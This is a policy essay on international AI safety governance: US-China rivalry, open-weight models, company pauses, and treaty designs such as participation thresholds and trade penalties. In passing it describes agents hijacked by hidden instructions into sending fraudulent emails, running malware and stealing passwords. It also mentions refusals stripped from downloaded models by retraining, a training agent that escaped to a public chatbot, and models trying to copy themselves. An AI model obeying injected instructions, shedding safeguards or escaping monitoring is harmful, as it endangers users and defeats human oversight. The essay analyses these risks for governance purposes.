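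The previous administration, under Joe Biden, responded differently to the same rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how it restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise, partly from fear that the first country to reach human-level AI would dominate permanently. But Biden also ordered developers to report their largest training runs, so fear of China is evidently compatible with more regulation as well as less. Some of the industry also had a financial interest in the idea of a race. Transformer notes that the data company Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

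Congress hasn't treated the China argument as decisive either. InfoCom reported in September that members of both parties were backing the FRONTIER Act, which would make AI companies submit new models to independent evaluators. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting another bill that would let the commerce secretary test models before release. OpenAI reportedly supported both. Both were still proposals, and the president may stop them.

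Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September, but he uses China as a reason to limit the slowdown. He has warned that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Anthropic had argued in May that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", and it wanted the United States and its allies to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

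In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on how carefully developers build it. He still opposed a complete stop, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Instead, he announced a six-week delay in training Anthropic's latest model, and said American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the delay would shorten a lead of that length by between 12% and 23%. On his reasoning, American companies have some time to work on safety before Chinese developers catch up, but not much.

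### Why rules on developers don't reach a published model

Open-weight models are a more immediate problem than any change in company policy, because they let people get around a standard that every member still keeps.

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can check each request, block dangerous answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Anthropic's protections against biological and chemical weapons work largely this way, with automatic filters, special access for trusted users and continual monitoring for new ways to get around them. A downloaded model comes with none of these protections, because the user runs it on private or rented chips and the developer never sees the questions.

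A published model includes the refusals its developer trained into it, but users can often remove them with a little more training on their own examples. If a regulator later decides that the model is too dangerous, it can order the developer to take down the official copy and act against businesses that offer the model to customers in the regulator's country, but it has no power over copies abroad. A rule therefore has to take effect before publication, when only the developer's own government can enforce it.

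Suppose a watchdog's members agreed to withhold a model that could break into hospital networks, but China had not joined. If Chinese models lagged by 6 to 12 months, somebody could download a similar one within a year. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The members' rule would only delay the danger, but it would still be worth having because defenders could use those months to repair the networks.

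Adoption of Chinese models is high enough to matter, and it extends beyond Alibaba's widely used Qwen models. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Download counts include automatic and repeated downloads, so they exaggerate the number of users.

The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. One set measured "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. The same DeepSeek model also complied with most openly malicious requests, which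 the American models mostly refused.

The center is part of a rival government, and its results are more than a year old. But DeepSeek published its model weights, so an institute from a third country could repeat many of the tests, which makes it riskier for the center to exaggerate.

These results are evidence that weaker safeguards exist outside the United States, but not that they have spread to American companies. If anything, they are mild evidence against such a spread, because the American models were still refusing nearly everything eight months after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. A single set of tests can't show whether the American models had become more or less strict over that time.

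American developers publish open-weight models too. OpenAI's gpt-oss was one of the four American models in the comparison, and Google and Meta have published other open-weight models.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

Events in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model until it could meet stricter security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by 18 August the company had also paused other work in which models could run code or use the internet, and had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra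 might have crossed the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that one of the new safeguards, a monitoring system, needs about 20% more computing, and that OpenAI made it compulsory for its most capable training runs. On the same chips, a 100-day run would take roughly 120 days. OpenAI adopted this requirement without any assurance that Google, Anthropic or DeepSeek would do the same.

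In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it said it had done this "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies kept comparable standards. It then proposed shared limits on how capable models may become, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code.

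OpenAI probably had little choice but to act. Its models had attacked another company and a training agent had reached a public chatbot, and more incidents could have brought lawsuits or new laws. A company can therefore have selfish reasons to be careful even when its rivals are not. The Next Web reported that OpenAI admitted it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, and no one has shown that pressure from rivals made it skip that precaution.

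Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because the company said no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its latest model from November to January and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they started trading. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would ruin the company.

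The sacrifice was still modest. METR, a non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all of that work had stopped for six weeks, which it didn't, a year at the new rate would have produced about 77% more progress than a year at the old one.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that other companies copy its good practices to attract staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this happens but argues that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself. Both effects are plausible, since a company can lead its rivals to adopt better standards and also to move faster.

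Lawyers have warned that if American companies slow down together, US law could treat this as an illegal agreement to limit production. Amodei has asked the government to consider an exemption, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks none is needed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, suspects that the leading companies' calls for strict safety could help them stay ahead and write the rules for everyone else.

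### When strict rules spread

A large market's rules can also spread beyond its borders. A developer that wants to sell in several places may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to run a different operation for each. OpenAI, for example, had no vote on the EU's code of practice, but it designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both that code and a Californian law.

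Companies' own standards have spread too. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and says these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This supports the optimistic case, but if lawmakers copy what companies already do, a company that weakens its framework may eventually weaken the law.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code in 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act still applies to both companies in Europe. Access to a big market is also a weaker incentive to follow rules on work that never reaches customers, such as the internal experiments that went wrong at OpenAI.

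China is another counterexample. It has added rules on labelling AI-generated content, approving public chatbots, and human-like AI companions, even though the United States, the outsider in this case, has no comparable federal rules. China's rules mostly serve purposes that Beijing values for domestic reasons, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do about a burdensome limit on training.

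### How much would have happened without China?

The table gives a judgment on each change, but none is certain, because nobody can observe an AI industry in which China doesn't compete.

| Change | Part played by competition | Main rivals or outsiders | Without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its pause promise | Stated reason, based on expected behaviour | Mostly American companies | Very probably the same |
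| OpenAI added its clause on rivals | Allows weaker safeguards in future | Any frontier developer | Probably the same |
| EU delayed its high-risk duties | One of several motives | United States and China | Probably a similar delay |
| Trump administration opposed a slowdown | Main public argument | China | Same position, but harder to defend |
| Free models got around safeguards | Direct effect | Chinese and American developers | A smaller problem |

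DeepSeek may have prompted OpenAI's clause, which came three months after DeepSeek's release of R1 shocked American companies. But OpenAI didn't name DeepSeek, and the clause would apply equally to a careless release by xAI or Meta.

The best reason to think China played a small part in weakening the company policies is that, by Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese models are usually further behind. The competitor closest behind a developer puts the most pressure on its precautions, and for Anthropic that is nearly always another American company. Anthropic has promised to delay when it has a clear lead, but it would hardly ever have one even if every Chinese developer shut down.

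American law could remove much of that pressure without China's agreement. If Congress required the same tests of every American developer, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer cite each other as a reason for weaker safeguards. If they then asked for exceptions because of DeepSeek or Alibaba, that would be much better evidence that China was weakening American standards than anything available now.

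## What could make joining worth more than staying out?

Joining could become the better choice for China and the United States if the agreement bound neither until both had joined, and if each would lose something by leaving later. Trade penalties alone probably wouldn't bring China in, because it is large and makes its own chips and models. As a reward for joining, Beijing would most value easier access to advanced chips, but Washington has been tightening its restrictions on them.

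### Making it expensive to stay out

In the basic game between two equally matched states, each gets a payoff of 3 if both join and 1 if neither does. If only one joins, it gets 0 and the outsider gets 4. Suppose members use an exclusion measure, such as a tariff or a ban on chip sales, that lowers the outsider's payoff from 4 to 2.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
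| A stays out | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the penalty, if B joins, A gets 3 by joining and 2 by staying out, so A should join too. If B stays out, A still gets 0 by joining and 1 by staying out, so neither state has a reason to join first.

The penalty also has to end when the outsider joins. If China lost 2 whether or not it was a member, then once its rival had joined, it would get 1 by joining and 2 by staying out, so it would stay out. America's existing chip controls are hard to treat as an exclusion measure for this reason. They already hurt China, and Washington doesn't appear to have offered to lift them in return for joining anything.

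### How the ozone treaty brought China in

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent because its members both threatened outsiders and paid joiners, and China joined. The official text, UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from outsiders in January 1990 and to stop exporting the chemicals to them in January 1993. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and stop buying those products from outsiders.

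China was vulnerable to both bans. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, report that China imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991. It also wanted to export refrigerators made with them. The ministry in charge of refrigerator makers therefore argued for joining. But the chemical ministry feared that new factories would have to close, and the State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to switch.

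The ministries compromised by agreeing that China would stay out until the treaty included financial and technical help. China and India then pressed for an international fund, and the members created one in 1990. China joined on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP, about 18 months before the export ban was due to start. Zhao and Ortolano consider the fund the dominant incentive. The trade bans gave some Chinese officials a reason to argue for joining, but the others would not agree without funding.

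An AI watchdog might find similar allies among Chinese companies that sell phones, cars or cloud services abroad. But it would have to act while China still depended on foreign supplies. By 1997 imports supplied only 5% of China's CFCs, so a ban on selling them to China would have done little. Chinese chipmakers are likewise trying to reduce their country's dependence on foreign chips, so a threat to withhold those chips will probably weaken over time.

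### How large would a tariff have to be?

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated what could make joining worthwhile in the case of climate change, which also tempts countries to free ride. In his model, club members make their own polluters pay at least an agreed price per tonne of carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

In one example, the price is $25 a tonne, all the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The table shows the US net gain in billions of dollars a year.

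| | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | −1.2 | 35.5 |
| United States stays out | 7.0 | −8.6 |
| Advantage of joining | −8.2 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion on cutting emissions as a member and avoid $10.7 billion of climate damage. As an outsider, it would spend only $0.3 billion and still avoid $7.3 billion of damage, mostly because of other countries' cuts. A 4% tariff would cost it $15.6 billion in trade if it stayed out. If it joined, it would gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, so most of the added incentive to join comes from imposing the tariff rather than avoiding it. That gain would shrink as more countries joined, leaving fewer to tax.

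Nordhaus ran the model for 15 countries and regions, with tariffs from 0% to 10%. None joined without a tariff. With a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff was enough to get the full benefit of cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of about 5% achieved nearly all of it. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring everyone in. With medium tariffs, the $100 club achieved a lower average carbon price than the $50 club, because most countries preferred to stay out and pay the tariff. China joined in 63% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 83% for the European Union.

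A watchdog that demanded a slowdown from the start could fail in the same way as the $100 club. It might achieve more by asking for containment standards, which are less of a burden on developers, and backing them with a moderate penalty.

The model leaves out retaliation, which matters a great deal with China. Nordhaus assumed that the treaty would change trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. In 2025 China answered American tariffs partly by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. It would probably retaliate against an AI club in a similar way.

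The tariffs might also cost China too little to make it join. Nordhaus estimated that an extra 1% American tariff on Chinese goods would reduce China's national income by 0.018%. If the loss grew in proportion, a 10% tariff would reduce it by about 0.18%. A larger club would do more damage, and his data are from 2011. But a government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power would accept a loss of that size.

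Newer work still supports the idea of a club. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) found that adding carbon taxes at the border would deliver only 3.4% of what ideal global carbon pricing could achieve, while a club that used border taxes to penalize countries for staying out could deliver 33% to 68%. For AI, this suggests that merely keeping unsafe Chinese models out of members' markets would have little effect on Beijing's choices. A broader penalty that ended when China joined would give it a stronger reason to change, but also to retaliate.

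### Certifying whole countries

Tariffs on goods are a clumsy way to control AI, because it mostly crosses borders as software. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme designed for AI, in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its laws met common safety standards and its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports made with uncertified countries' AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

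Governments would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Under these suggested thresholds, a developer could train a model that needs a licence in a data centre too small to need one, because about 290 chips could reach 10^24 operations in 100 days.

Under this scheme, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate, and one that stopped enforcing them could become an outsider itself. That gives each member a reason to enforce the restrictions, whereas in most treaties punishing an outsider hurts the members too, so each hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme could also draw countries out, because if one very large market left, others might follow.

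Aviation already works somewhat like this. The United States can ban another country's airlines if that country fails to meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if the issuing country meets the agency's minimum requirements. China therefore has some experience judging other countries' regulators by an international standard.

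China might like the scheme because Chinese officials would inspect Chinese companies, while the international organisation checked whether those officials did their job. The scheme would also answer Donald Trump's objection to opening American laboratories to a rival. But Washington would have to trust Chinese regulators. Local officials may protect a company that brings jobs and prestige to their city, and the factories that made banned CFC-11 show that Beijing doesn't always know what companies are doing. The international organisation could make spot checks, although under Trager and colleagues' proposal it would monitor companies itself mainly when their own government asked.

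Knowing which imports to ban would also be hard. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but can't tell whether an engineer used Alibaba's Qwen to design a car door. Negotiators of the ozone treaty had a similar problem with goods made using the banned chemicals but not containing them. They gave members until 1994 to decide whether banning such goods was feasible. AI will soon be involved in making almost everything, so a watchdog would do better to limit its rules to online AI services and devices that run a model.

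Even that would hurt the members, because many of their companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models. China can't withdraw those models, but a strict ban would force the companies to replace them. Their governments would hear a lot of complaints before China felt any pressure.

Exclusion measures would therefore work better on smaller countries than on China. If the United States, Europe and Japan all took part, China would face a serious loss of markets, though it could retaliate. If only the Call's first 20 signatories took part, they would have little left to withhold. They include the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, but the Dutch government already stops it from selling its most advanced machines to China. A country that hosts foreign data centres and depends on imported chips is much easier to persuade. Bringing in several such countries would leave developers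 fewer places to avoid the rules, even if China never joined.

### Offering technology to those who keep the rules

States can also reward restraint. In return for a country's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that have the technology promised to share it. About 190 states belong.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states civilian nuclear technology in exchange for not building weapons, but this exchange has a poor record with some of the countries that mattered most. India built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with it anyway. If outsiders eventually get the reward, other states learn that they can wait. We can also learn little about China from the treaty, because China joined as a recognised nuclear power and didn't have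 to give up its weapons.

Sam Altman's proposal to make AI technology available to countries that follow the rules would tempt countries with no advanced models of their own. China would gain less, because its models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Access to American models would save it those months at most, and Beijing wouldn't want its companies to depend on a service that Washington could switch off.

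Events in June 2026 gave China good reason to worry about losing access. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how, on 2 June, Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The order stayed in force until 1 July. If NATO could lose access for nearly three weeks, a Chinese ministry could hardly count on keeping it. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners approved by the US government, so Altman isn't free to choose who gets his company's technology.

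Chips would be a much better offer, since China has far less computing power than the United States. Washington could relax some of its export controls on chips in return for inspections of the data centres that received them. American critics would say that this helps a rival catch up, and that nobody could take the chips back if China later left the watchdog.

The ozone fund's payment system offers a way to reduce that risk. From 1998, the fund could pay China in annual instalments to convert an entire industry, such as the makers of fire-extinguishing chemicals. China received each instalment only if it had met that year's targets. The United States could also sell chips in annual batches, with each batch dependent on the previous year's inspections. The batches would need to be fairly small, because 29,000 chips are enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The inspectors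 would also have to start work before the first delivery.

A reward can still influence a country after it has joined. China had received more from the fund than any other country. When scientists found the illegal CFC-11 emissions in 2018, Japan warned that it might struggle to keep supporting the fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing the gas (Yang, 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*).

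China would also have reason to be suspicious, because the rewards might stop once it had joined. In December 1994 the ozone fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts thought rich countries had slowed their payments because developing countries had already signed up. Chinese officials pushed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals early, partly because they feared the money would run out.

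Certification wouldn't remove this suspicion. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, so China could meet every safety standard and still have its orders refused. To make the offer credible, Washington would have to promise that certified countries could buy at least some kinds of chip. Congress could put the promise into law, which would make it harder for the next president to break.

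Beijing's complaint about technology denial is also partly about fairness. Chinese officials regard the chip controls as unjust, so they may see a promise to relax them as a demand that China make concessions for something it should already have. A clause in the ozone treaty let members trade with an outsider if they found that it fully complied with the rules and had submitted data to prove it. A similar clause would let China receive the benefits of an AI agreement by following its rules, without joining an organisation that others had founded. That would make it harder to call the agreement an exclusive club, although China would have to join to get a vote when members judged its compliance.

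### An agreement that waits for both powers

A participation threshold protects the state that signs first. Suppose the agreement takes effect only when both A and B have signed. If only one signs, neither has to hold back, and both get 1, as they do now.

| | B signs | B doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A doesn't sign | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With the threshold, A loses nothing by signing if B refuses, and gets 3 instead of 1 if B signs. A can't get the lone outsider's 4 by refusing, because B wouldn't hold back unless A signed too. With only two states, the threshold gives both a reason to sign even without an exclusion measure.

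Once the agreement takes effect, a state is again tempted to leave or secretly cheat, because it could get 4 while the other still kept the rules. An exclusion penalty of 2 would lower that to 2, less than the 3 it gets by staying. The threshold gets both states to join, and the penalty helps keep them in, provided inspectors notice cheating in time.

A watchdog could base its threshold on computing power instead of naming countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so any threshold above 85% would require both. Negotiators would have to update the figures, because a third country might build enough data centres to change the result.

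Climate treaties have used similar rules, with mixed results. The Paris Agreement needed 55 countries with 55% of global emissions to join before it could take effect, and it did so less than a year after governments adopted it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also needed 55 countries, including enough rich and former communist ones to account for 55% of that group's emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the others couldn't reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

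A threshold for entry into force lets a country whose ratification is needed delay the treaty or ask for favours. The nuclear test ban is the worst case, since it still hasn't taken effect 30 years after it opened for signature. China and the United States could stall an AI agreement in the same way, each blaming the other.

This objection is weaker for a slowdown than it seems, because neither country would accept one while the other raced ahead. Each therefore has a veto in practice, whether or not the treaty grants one. But urgent, inexpensive measures shouldn't need both countries' approval.

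### Smaller agreements first

States give up less under a narrower agreement. In the version of the game with an expected harm of 2 from accidents, a state should join if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to join. If a narrow agreement reduces the gain from staying out from 1 to 0.2 but prevents only half of the harm, that threshold falls to 20%.

Incident reporting is a good candidate because a developer can report an accident without slowing down. Sam Daws, an adviser to Oxford University's AI governance programme, went a little further in an August interview with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He saw limited political support for an international agency that would evaluate models before release, but thought governments might accept an independent body to monitor shared risks afterwards. It could watch for collusion between AI agents, models that try to copy themselves,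 and dangerous changes to open-weight models. He also saw room for China to attend meetings of the international testing network and to start separate safety talks with Britain and the EU. These were his own views, but the fact that a state newspaper printed them suggests that the subject isn't taboo in Beijing.

Monitoring after release comes too late for the most dangerous open-weight models, because people will have copied them by then. Governments might therefore agree separately to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in this, even though they disagree about much else in AI.

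They have acted on it before. In 2004 the Security Council unanimously required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups, and China voted in favour. The decision binds all UN members, so no state can opt out by declining to sign. But it relies on governments to report on themselves, and a similar decision on AI would probably have the same weakness.

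The AI version would conflict with China's support for open-source software if it stopped companies from publishing their most capable models. A rule limited to models that fail an agreed test for helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks would affect far fewer models. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 because of its hacking skills, so at least one Chinese company already sees a reason for such limits.

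China and the United States could also check each other before anyone built a wider body. Argentina and Brazil, then rivals, did this with their nuclear programmes. In 1991 they created a joint agency under which Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. They brought in the IAEA through a further agreement that December, and by 1998 both had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had an easier task than Washington and Beijing, because neither had a bomb to hide and both had recently returned to civilian rule. But they began inspections before they fully trusted each other, and the wider system later built on those inspections.

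### Starting without China

If Beijing won't join at first, other countries could write the standards and invite it later. Trager and colleagues recommend preparing for this alongside negotiations that include everyone. They argue that a smaller group may be the only way to reach agreement soon, and that the possibility of such a group may encourage reluctant states to agree.

The ozone treaty began without China, which joined four years after governments adopted it. In 1989 the G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. China became a member in 2007. Both cases show that China will join an organisation it didn't found. But China joined the task force 18 years after it began, and the ozone treaty's members had to change the terms to get China's agreement.

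The danger is that a coalition becomes a bloc against China. The network of AI safety institutes formed without China in 2024. Since then, China has presented its own equivalent and founded WAICO, while American officials have drafted a warning to partners about joining too many groups. If a coalition now wrote safety rules and used them to restrict trade with China, Beijing could portray the rules as another attempt to hold the country back, and Chinese companies might then avoid even the sensible ones.

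That danger is a reason to choose the coalition's terms carefully, but not to wait indefinitely. The coalition could publish conditions for joining that don't depend on a country's political system. It could also copy the IAEA, which reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues think a similar rule might help with AI. China would know before joining that it would qualify for a seat immediately, without having to campaign for one.

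The value of joining also depends heavily on whether the United States takes part. A coalition with neither the United States nor China would have only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized countries to build their own frontier models together, starting with a small group and expanding later. This would give those countries something valuable to share or withhold, but it would also add another competitor to the AI race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that such a partnership wouldn't automatically favour safety, and they expect Europe to remain well behind the United States in computing power through 2030.

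A coalition of any size could start with its less burdensome rules. Members could adopt common tests, incident reports and containment standards at once, since these would protect them even if China ignored them. The treaty could also include a slowdown rule that took effect only when states with more than 85% of the world's AI computing power had joined, so members wouldn't have to hold back while China raced ahead. Beijing would know exactly what it was agreeing to before it joined.
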